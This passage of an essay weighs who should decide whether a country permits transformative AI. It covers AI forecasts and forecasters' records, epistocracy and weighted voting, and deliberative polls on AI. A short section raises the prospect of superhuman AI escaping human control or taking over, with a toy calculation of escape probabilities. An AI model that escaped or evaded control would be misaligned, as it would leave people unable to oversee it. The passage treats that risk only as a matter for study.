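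The 39 percent figure is less certain than its sample size suggests. It comes from an online panel that people chose to join, the kind of poll Roser excludes, and it leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". If 12 to 21 percent gave that answer to this question, only about 31 to 34 percent of all the adults asked expected such a discovery. But neither problem could plausibly explain the 52-point gap.

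The public also expects AI to advance. Park describes how the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth they implied. The median implied growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 5.4 percent among American adults, roughly twice the usual rate, and 17.1 percent among employees. These results depend on the model, and few of these people would have named such figures themselves.

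In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. This suggests that the public and the staff disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and how useful it will be, and much less about the effect on jobs. If so, better evidence about capabilities could bring their expectations closer together. The public's expectations may already be shifting, since its figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39 to 44 percent when the pollster repeated the survey in September.

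The staff may be better informed. They use the technology every day, and 59 percent say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use it at work. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and they then work alongside colleagues who expect the same. Their 91 percent is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions would be.

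### Experts outside the companies

A broader panel is more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that included AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey asked about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), defined as AI that anyone can buy, that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

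The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives this century. If we multiply by the 80 percent chance that it does, the probabilities become about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these figures AGI does not become more likely than not until the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

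The same experts gave bolder forecasts when the institute asked about AI's impact on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. On average they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will be at least a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. That is higher than the probability they gave to AGI by about the same date, which seems odd. Perhaps they think AI could transform society without beating professionals in every occupation. The gap may also be partly due to the 35 percent being an average, which a few very bold experts can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians.

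An older survey shows even more clearly how much wording affects experts' forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined forecast gave even odds of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet this seemingly minor change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years.

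Experts are also more optimistic than the public about whether AI will be good for people. In the 2026 panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. But two months earlier, Pew had found that 16 percent of Americans expected a positive effect on society over the same period. These two estimates of public opinion differ by more than the public and experts do in the panel, so comparing experts in one survey with the public in another could be very misleading.

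### Have the experts earned trust?

Expert opinion deserves extra weight only if experts have been right more often than other people. The best test of this for AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

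AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). Specialists had given a 21 to 44 percent chance to scores as high as those the models achieved, and superforecasters 7 to 20 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

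Events that good forecasters give a 10 percent chance should sometimes happen. Four such surprises in the same direction would be much stronger evidence of poor forecasting if they were independent. These weren't, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models would raise all four results at once, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake. The superforecasters' excellent records on other subjects didn't prevent it, as the reference-class problem would lead us to expect.

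AI researchers' own forecasts had the same fault. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022 researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they moved the date up to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. In that same year, their forecast for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

More recent forecasts may also be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed,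 METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year.

The public did almost as well as the experts on that question, but the groups differed on when models would manage eight-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's figure was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the length of task models can manage would rise from just over three hours in May to eight hours by November 2026, more than a year before the earliest of the three medians.

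This record gives some reason to trust AI specialists over superforecasters, and superforecasters over the public, about how soon AI will reach a given level. It also gives voters a reason to expect AI to reach that level sooner than the typical expert predicts. But forecasters may not keep underestimating AI progress. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and today's forecasters could overcorrect after so many surprises.

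### 2027 or 2050?

The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo and his co-authors belong to, now gives much earlier dates than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

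The forecast for 2027 and the panel's median of 2050 are for different events. An AI system could replace the researchers at an AI company and still be unable to run a hospital or win a court case. The panel's definition of AGI also requires that the system be on sale below a price limit and that most of the panel agree it exists, and both requirements could add years.

These differences don't explain the whole disagreement. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is in most respects a harder target than AI that beats the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder target roughly even odds before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20 percent chance of the easier one by 2039.

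Part of the remaining gap exists because the panel answered six months earlier. In between, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months before, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

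They had felt increasingly confident in that model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more sure. They deserve credit for publishing exact forecasts, admitting the surprise and changing their minds. But a national campaign can easily last three months, and voters relying on the group would have heard quite different advice in August and November.

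In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they changed their minds too much. He examined METR's report and largely confirmed it, but he points out that it concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI research will speed up. They doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master everything else, because that may require data from fields where it is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who already doubted that the step would be quick.

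*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other forecasters who revised their views after the report. They include Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. The article also covers the many sceptics. Much of this change followed a single report, so a voter who counts each new forecast as separate evidence would be counting METR's estimate several times.

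Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the date. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They therefore urge countries to reform their institutions and become more resilient. If they are right, whether "permit" is correct could depend less on what the system can do than on a country's regulators, courts and employers, about which AI specialists have no particular expertise.

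They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is also a reason for caution about the forecasting records, which come mostly from tests that someone could score. Forecasters who learn to predict AI's results on exams and software tasks may still misjudge how well it would negotiate a treaty or manage a company.

### No record on control

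Some parts of the referendum question are therefore much easier to check than others. Forecasts of near-term capabilities are the easiest, because they come due within a year or two and independent evaluators score the results. Forecasts of effects on jobs and growth are harder. They can eventually be compared with official statistics, but economists will still argue about how much of any change was due to AI, and the largest predicted effects are some years away.

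Nobody has a track record of judging whether people could control systems smarter than themselves, because nobody has yet tried to control one that exceeds human experts at nearly everything. In the poll that Mousicos reports, 61 percent of voters thought humans would keep little or no control. Experts are divided, and many are unsure. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from machines that can do every task were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

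Success at forecasting capabilities is weak evidence of good judgment about control. A specialist who predicted the Olympiad result understood how quickly models were improving at mathematics, but that is little help in judging whether a very capable system would follow instructions when nobody could check its work. Voters can see from the capabilities record in which direction experts have erred and correct for it, but they don't know whether experts have been too worried about control or not worried enough.

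Experience would also settle the matter slowly. Suppose one expert says that each new system smarter than people has a 5 percent chance of escaping control, and another says 50 percent. If the first system stays under control, the odds in favour of the first expert rise by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5). Starting from even odds, it would take five controlled systems in a row to reach 20 to 1, even if each were an independent test. If the second expert were right, the chance of all five staying under control would be only about 3 percent.

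Voters would have to decide whom to believe. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 43 percent trust independent experts. That preference makes sense if voters are worried about conflicts of interest. But independent experts may have less evidence, because company researchers can often examine unreleased systems and internal tests that outsiders never see.

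## Would giving more power to the knowledgeable do better?

A country could give experts more power instead of leaving voters to work out which experts to believe. Epistocracy is any system that gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable. Plato wanted philosophers to rule outright, but modern epistocrats mostly propose keeping elections and changing who can vote or how much each vote counts.

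### From Mill to Brennan

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that every citizen should have at least one vote and that better-educated citizens should have more. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, finds two motives for this proposal. Mill feared that the largest and least educated class could pass laws in its own interest without persuading anyone else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

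Estlund considers Mill's proposal formidable because it accepts much of what democrats say about large groups. Aristotle objected to Plato that even the wisest person usually decides better with others. Mill can agree, since everyone takes part under his scheme. But the value of many opinions doesn't imply that they should all count equally.

The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He imagines a jury that ignored the evidence, another that relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicted a man for being a Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be wrong, even if the defendant were guilty. He thinks the same applies to elections, because governments can also take away people's property, liberty and lives, and citizens can't opt out. He concludes that people have a right to have such decisions made competently,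 and that universal suffrage violates it. His remedy is an exam for voters, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

Brennan calls people competent if they decide carefully and reasonably, whether or not they are likely to be right. A jury that studies the evidence but is fooled by a clever forgery still meets his standard. This makes the right to a competent electorate easier to satisfy in the AI referendum, since people can study the safety evidence even if nobody knows how often those who do so are right. But Brennan's argument could also justify excluding careless voters without evidence that careful ones would choose better.

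Brennan and others have suggested several forms of epistocracy, which would work roughly as follows in the referendum:

| Form | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Restricted suffrage | Only people who pass an exam can vote |
| Plural voting | Everyone votes, but more knowledgeable people get extra votes |
| Epistocratic veto | Everyone votes, but a council of experts can block the technology |
| Enfranchisement lottery | A random sample of citizens studies the question, and only they can vote |
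| Enlightened preference voting | Everyone votes and takes a quiz, and the government estimates how the country would have voted with perfect scores |

### How many votes should an expert get?

Mathematics offers some support for unequal votes. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984, that there is a best way to weight votes if people err independently and we know how competent each of them is. A voter with competence $p$ should have a weight of

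$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each vote multiplies the odds that the alternative it supports is correct by $p/(1-p)$, as in List's formula for reading a majority, but this factor now differs from voter to voter. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if both sides were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the side with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct.

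An expert with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of about 1.39, and a voter with a competence of 0.55 has one of about 0.20, so the expert should count for about seven such voters. An expert at 0.9 should count for about eleven, and someone at exactly 1/2 should count for nothing. Strnad (2025) notes in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that the weight is negative below 1/2, because a person who is usually wrong is still informative if we do the opposite of what they say.

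These weights solve the earlier problem in which adding two colleagues with a competence of 0.6 to an expert with a competence of 0.9 reduced the committee's reliability to 0.792. With the best weights, the expert outweighs both colleagues, so the committee is right with probability 0.9. Overruling the expert would take at least six such colleagues voting together.

The formula supports Mill's extra votes better than Brennan's exam, because it gives some weight to anyone with a competence above 1/2, and excluding those people wastes information. Weighting votes also makes less difference in a nation than in a committee. Thirty million independent voters with a competence of 0.55 would almost certainly be right with equal votes, so extra votes for experts could improve almost nothing. They could help a large electorate much only if ordinary voters' competence is too low, or their errors too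 strongly correlated, for the original theorem to apply.

### When the experts are wrong together

The result depends heavily on knowing the experts' competence and on their erring independently. Suppose a council of 101 people has ten experts, whom everyone believes to have a competence of 0.8, and 91 other members with a competence of 0.55. The table gives the approximate chance that the council is right under three voting rules, with a coin toss to settle ties:

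| | Experts err independently | Experts always vote alike | Experts' competence is really 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote each | 94% | 87% | 79% |
| Seven votes per expert | 99% | 80% | 53% |
| Only experts vote | 98% | 80% | 38% |

If the assumptions are correct, giving each expert seven votes reduces the council's chance of a mistake from about 6 percent to 1 percent. But if the experts all rely on the same study and always vote alike, their ten opinions provide no more information than one. Giving them seventy votes in total then makes the council do worse than it would with equal votes. It would do best if the whole group of experts shared seven votes, which would make it right 88 percent of the time. Extra votes do even more harm if the experts are less competent on this question than on the ones that earned them their reputation.

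The same problem can affect voters who aren't experts. Strnad gives an example in which 3,000 voters with a competence of about 0.525 all copy a single internet post. The formula would give them a combined weight three hundred times that of one independent specialist with a competence of 0.731, though together they should get only a tenth of the specialist's weight. The group is then right with probability 0.525, compared with 0.731 if it had followed the specialist.

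Knowing each expert's average accuracy is not enough to decide how many votes experts should get as a group. Suppose each expert is right 90 percent of the time when the evidence points towards the truth, which happens seven times out of eight, and 10 percent of the time when it is misleading. Each is then right 80 percent of the time overall, so a single expert deserves seven votes. But the majority of a thousand such experts is right only 87.5 percent of the time, so together they deserve about ten votes, rather than seven thousand.

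If ordinary voters also rely on the same evidence as one another, their votes too amount to only a few independent ones. The choice is then roughly between two opinions, the experts' and the public's. When they disagree, it is better to follow whichever is right more often on similar questions. That could be a strong argument for following the experts, but nobody can yet make that comparison for an unprecedented question.

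### Who would qualify?

Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of them than others, but he denies that their knowledge entitles them to rule. A nutritionist who knows what I should eat has no right to force me to eat it, and I can reply, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" In his view, any distribution of power has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and no test of competence would meet that standard.

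Brennan replies that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being bosses, which is a weaker claim than that experts should be bosses. He also points out that democracies already exclude children, even though any particular voting age is open to reasonable objection, since some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults. Brennan thinks that if this injustice is tolerable, so is the injustice of a well-run voter exam, especially as people who fail could study and try again.

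The comparison with a voting age is a good reply to the claim that any imperfect test is unacceptable. Estlund is inclined to defend the exclusion of children, and admits that it raises an important challenge to his argument. But the comparison is limited because an exam could exclude the same people all their lives, while almost everyone eventually turns eighteen. Officials also can't easily change who turns eighteen before the next election.

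An exam on AI would also be much harder to agree on than a voting age. It could cover machine learning, computer security, labour economics or the history of regulation, and few people know all of these well. An engineer might understand how developers train a model but not know how it would affect wages. An exam could also fail people who vote well. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever and reasonable sister.

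The designers of a driving test can check whether people who pass have fewer accidents. Ingham and Wiens (2021), in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, point out that validating a voting test the same way would require knowing which votes were correct, which is usually what people disagree about. For AI, a government could check whether high scorers are better at forecasting what systems will be able to do next year, but that skill is weak evidence of good judgment about control.

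### Are the knowledgeable unrepresentative?

Estlund's demographic objection is that educated people may differ from everyone else in ways that make them worse at ruling. They might be disproportionately rich, for instance, and fail to notice what poor people need. A country could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population in class, race and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain too many people with a harmful trait that nobody can measure or has thought to look for. He thinks a reasonable suspicion of this, even without proof, is enough to make the scheme unacceptable.

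In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan replies that actual electorates are unrepresentative too, because advantaged people vote at higher rates. When he ranks systems by how much extra influence they give to the advantaged, enlightened preference voting and the lottery do better than ordinary democracy, and plural voting and restricted suffrage do worst. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he adds that arguments that epistocracy would harm disadvantaged people often rest on questionable empirical assumptions. One of these is that people vote selfishly, which he thinks they mostly don't.

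The comparison with turnout is fair if a mismatch between voters and citizens is unjust in itself, but it does not show that a more knowledgeable electorate would choose better. Ingham and Wiens argue that epistocrats have given no good reason to believe that it would. They compare knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with. Similarly, knowledge could improve everyone's judgment, and the people who acquire it could still be worse judges than those who don't.

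Suppose "forbid" is correct, and half the country is enthusiastic about technology. Knowledge raises everyone's chance of voting correctly by ten percentage points, but enthusiasts are more likely to study AI:

| | Share who pass the exam | Correct votes among those who pass | Correct votes among those who fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiasts | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 80% | 70% |

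In an ordinary referendum, 52.5 percent of voters choose correctly and "forbid" wins. Among people who pass the exam, only 48 percent choose correctly, because four-fifths of them are enthusiasts. Limiting the vote to them therefore reverses a correct decision, even though every individual would vote better after studying. If "permit" were correct, the same bias could improve the result.

The bias might also run the other way. Some people learn about AI because it frightens them, and an exam might select them instead. Ingham and Wiens conclude that we can't infer from the value of knowledge that the people who have it would choose better. They stress that this doesn't prove that epistocracy would do worse, or that universal suffrage is better.

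### Correcting the votes, or training the voters

To avoid this problem, Brennan prefers the enlightened preference method that Althaus and others used to study elections. The government would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check its calculations. Because the method compares people of the same class, race and gender, it doesn't simply give power to the groups that score highest.

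But Ingham and Wiens object, as critics of Althaus's simulations do, that the method can't correct for traits that nobody has measured, such as ambition. The problem could be severe for questions about AI. If only one retired person in ten thousand got a perfect score, the estimate for all retired people would depend heavily on a few unusual people, many of whom might be former engineers.

Citizens would also have to accept a result that they could not confirm by counting the ballots. If 53 percent voted to forbid AI and the government announced that an informed public would have permitted it, that majority could check the arithmetic but might reasonably reject the model used to estimate informed opinion.

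The political philosopher Claudio López-Guerra proposed an enfranchisement lottery, which avoids the statistical problem more simply. It chooses citizens at random and then teaches them, so the voters differ from the public only in what they have learned. Ingham and Wiens agree that their objection doesn't apply if nearly everyone chosen takes part and the teaching helps. However, Brennan's version adds an exam at the end, and people who fail can't vote, so the electorate is again a selected group.

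### Experts who work for AI companies

The most obvious trait that could accompany knowledge of AI is a conflict of interest, and a conflicted minority can decide a vote even if the independent experts are quite good. Suppose 1,000 specialists qualify to vote, and 300 of them work for developers and always vote to permit. A majority to forbid then requires 501 votes from the other 700, or about 72 percent. If those 700 each have a competence of 0.7, only about 490 of them will vote to forbid when that is correct, so "permit" will usually win.

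Ingham and Wiens say that we rightly exclude experts with conflicts of interest from decisions, or at least require them to disclose those conflicts. Excluding company staff from a vote on AI would lose some of the best-informed people. A reasonable compromise would be to take evidence from them without giving them extra votes.

That wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. A university researcher may depend on a company's funding or hope to work there, and someone who has built a career on warning about AI also has a reputation to protect.

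### Who would write the exam?

Even a voter competence test that could work if run honestly would be tempting to rig. Bagg (2018), in *The Power of the Multitude*, argues that governments would use such tests to keep themselves in power. He compares this to gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Gerrymandering is limited because each district has to contain a certain number of people. But a party that controlled the test could remove its opponents' voters altogether, win more easily and then adjust the test again.

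Bagg also expects parties to respond to an honest exam by coaching their supporters. The coaching would be expensive and make parties more dependent on rich donors, while teaching people little except how to pass. In an AI referendum, companies could offer free coaching to people who already favoured "permit".

Brennan admits that exams are open to abuse, and that the countries that most need one might run it worst. He suggests that public suspicion might keep officials honest, and proposes trying an exam in one American state first, such as New Hampshire. A trial like this would be a fairly good test of whether officials can run an exam honestly, but would show much less about whether the people who pass are better judges of transformative AI.

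An exam for a single referendum would be less dangerous in one respect, because a government couldn't use it to win later elections. But the government would only have to rig the exam once. It could choose questions about how AI models work, which favour people in the industry, or questions about past accidents and security breaches, which favour the industry's critics. Either set would look like a reasonable test of knowledge, and the choice between them could decide the referendum.

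Bagg also doubts that exams would improve elections much, because voters choose between parties rather than policies and mostly follow their social identities. This argument applies less well to a referendum, where people vote on the policy itself and knowledge could matter more. Identity could still dominate if the parties took opposite sides.

### Do the experts know enough?

In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman challenges the assumption that experts know enough to rule. Gunn explains in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory* that Friedman judges technocracy, or government by experts, by its own standard of reliably solving social problems. According to the economics website Econlib, Friedman thinks technocrats need to know which problems exist and how serious they are, what causes them, how to relieve those causes, and whether the costs,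 including unexpected ones, will exceed the benefits.

Friedman's main reason for doubt is that people have different ideas, so two people in the same situation may interpret it differently and act differently. This produces "some degree of behavioral unpredictability", as Econlib quotes him. A technocrat who knows everyone's circumstances may still not know how they will respond to a policy.

Much of the AI question depends on predictions of this kind. If a country forbids the technology, some developers may obey, some may move abroad and others may continue in secret. If it permits the technology, the results will depend on what employers, criminals and foreign governments do with it. A computer scientist has no special knowledge of any of these groups. Varied human opinions matter less for predicting whether the system itself would follow instructions, but the experts lack experience with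 that question.

Friedman's argument probably proves less than it seems to. Insurers can predict roughly how many drivers will crash without knowing what any of them is thinking, because individual differences often average out. Prediction is hardest when a policy is so new that nobody has observed the average response, as is the case here, so the argument is a reason to distrust confident experts. But voters would need the same predictions to choose well and have no better way to make them, so it gives no reason to expect more from the public.

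Friedman would prefer to give people more freedom to leave arrangements that don't suit them, so that fewer decisions depend on anyone's predictions. That can work for schools or employers, but people couldn't easily leave a world that transformative AI had changed.

### Lending power to experts

A democracy can reject epistocracy and still leave some technical questions to experts. Democracies already let experts approve medicines and inspect aircraft, and Bagg thinks successful democracies depend on some institutions of this kind. Citizens with equal votes still elect the legislature, which gives an agency its powers and can take them back. In an epistocracy, people who fail the exam have no equal vote with which to change the rules.

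Ingham and Wiens think delegation is safest when the experts' other traits don't affect their judgment. For example, engineers may be richer than average, but that probably won't affect which of two bridge designs they consider stronger. Measuring whether an AI system can help someone break into a power station is fairly similar to comparing bridge designs, but deciding whether the country should accept the remaining risk is not.

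Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that well-designed elections already put unusually competent people in charge, without anyone having to agree beforehand on who they are. Officeholders have stronger reasons to learn than ordinary voters do, because their votes are much more likely to affect the outcome and they can lose their jobs if things go badly. Elections can also select people who were more able before they took office.

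The first of these effects can be very large. In the earlier example, a month of study was worth a third of a cent to a citizen who voted with 30 million others. On a nine-member commission, if each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote either way, a member's vote decides the result about 27 percent of the time, so the same month would be worth about \$2,700.

The threat of dismissal is a less reliable check on officials who make decisions about transformative AI. Landa and Pevnick argue that voters can hold officials to account without understanding policy, because it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. But suppose a commission permitted an AI system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. The commission would have a 96 percent chance of completing a four-year term without one, and voters might reward it for a mistake.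 If the commission wrongly forbade a safe system, voters might never see what they had missed.

Voters can also take back a commission's powers but may be unable to reverse what it has done. This is a reason to let experts block a dangerous system but not to let them permit one on their own. Suppose the electorate is right 70 percent of the time and the commission 80 percent, whether the correct choice is to permit or to forbid, and the country permits a system only if both approve. If their errors are independent, the chance of permitting a system that the country should forbid falls from 30 percent with the electorate alone to 6 percent, while the chance of refusing one that it should permit rises from 30 percent to 44 percent.

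If the commission is wrong only when the voters are wrong too, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading tests, the chance of wrongly permitting the system falls only to 20 percent. The commission would therefore be more useful if it could demand evidence the public hasn't seen, such as companies' internal test results. If it blocked a system without good reason, voters could elect a government that would replace its members, though they would go without the system's benefits in the meantime.

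## Can deliberation or splitting the question help?

A country could instead leave the decision with ordinary citizens but have them deliberate first, by hearing evidence and discussing it before they vote. It could also split the question and give them only the parts they are likely to judge well.

### Better informed but more alike

Deliberation affects both of the jury theorem's conditions, competence and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as sharing sources. When Anna tells Ben what she has read, he has more evidence, which usually raises his competence. But her source now influences both their votes, so they are more likely to make the same errors.

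The gain in individual competence from deliberation and the loss of independence can cancel out exactly. Suppose three people each hold one piece of evidence, and each piece independently points to the correct alternative with probability 0.6. If they vote without talking, the majority is right with probability 0.648. If they share everything and follow whichever side has more evidence, each person's competence rises to 0.648, but they always vote alike, so the majority is still right with probability 0.648.

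Discussion helps more when some evidence is stronger than the rest. In the earlier committee of one expert and two weaker colleagues, a majority vote was right 79.2 percent of the time. If the three compare their evidence and recognise which piece is strongest, they are right 90 percent of the time. This matches the accuracy of ideally weighted votes, without needing an exam to identify the expert first.

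One piece of evidence can also change what another means. One person may know that an AI system passed every safety test, and another that its developers trained it on the answers. A vote would only count their opinions, while a conversation could reveal that the test results are worthless. But groups often fail to combine what their members know. In experiments that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus began in 1985, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and only the complete set reveals the best choice. Groups tend to talk mostly about the facts that everyone already knew, and they often choose wrongly.

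When a large electorate shares its evidence, the majority is wrong whenever that evidence is misleading, which was 30 percent of the time in the earlier example. Deliberation that only makes people follow the evidence more closely won't fix this. If discussion exposed the misleading evidence in half of those cases, so that voters were no longer fooled, the majority would be right 85 percent of the time instead of 70.

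### What people learn about AI in a weekend

The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method called Deliberative Polling. Researchers survey a representative sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and then answer a second survey. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

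Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll of this kind in which 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing how chatbots should behave. One quiz question asked what kind of data large language models use for training. These are the percentages who answered correctly:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 22.9 | 27.3 |
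| Germany | 27.7 | 41.3 |
| Spain | 12.9 | 21.2 |
| United States | 19.5 | 24.4 |

Scores on another question in the same quiz rose more, by 7 to 21 points. But after a weekend of briefings and experts, most people in every country still didn't know what the systems learn from. A similar poll of about 900 people in five other countries a year later also had mixed results. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still found technical subjects difficult, such as why AI produces false statements. Whether developers could control a system that exceeds human experts is a harder question than what AI systems learn from or why they produce false statements.

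Opinions also changed in the 2023 poll. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 points in each country, including from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States. Nobody can say whether this brought opinion closer to the truth. Meta, which makes chatbots, ran the event with Stanford researchers and chose the countries, although an advisory committee vetted the materials. Only about a third of the people the pollsters interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39 percent of those invited did. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may still differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

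Newer polls have turned to regulation and to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms used in areas such as employment, health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A month later, 503 Americans and Indians considered what agents should be allowed to do. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as getting the user's approval before finalizing an action. These findings are useful to a company designing an agent, but less so in the referendum, where people disagree about whether such a safeguard would constrain a much more capable system.

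### Who moves whom

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion simply pulls everyone towards the middle, which would make people more alike without making them wiser. Using the 2023 chatbot poll and an earlier one about the metaverse, Meta's virtual world, they ranked people from most opposed to most supportive on each question, before and after deliberation. On 93 percent of the AI questions and 97 percent of the metaverse questions, deliberation reshuffled the ranking more than just answering two surveys did.

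Goyal and colleagues read this as a sign that people reconsidered their views. That is plausible, but people who had become confused would also change places. Members of the control groups consistently moved closer together just by answering the same survey twice, while people who deliberated sometimes moved closer and sometimes further apart. Without a control group, researchers could therefore credit discussion with a consensus that would have appeared anyway.

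In a third event, on political reform and on climate and the economy, the researchers linked transcripts from 116 small groups to changes of opinion. Groups tended to move towards the side that members had spoken up for, and even those who had stayed silent on a topic moved that way. The link was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples and anecdotes, but not where they offered new information. These are only correlations, but if deliberation worked mainly by pooling evidence, we would expect new information to matter most.

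Findings on polarization are just as mixed. Cass Sunstein found that people who already agree become more extreme when they talk to one another, while *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that moderated discussion among diverse people appears to bring them closer. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers in which increases and decreases in polarization were about equally common. A group can converge on a mistake, so neither an increase nor a decrease shows whether its members became more competent.

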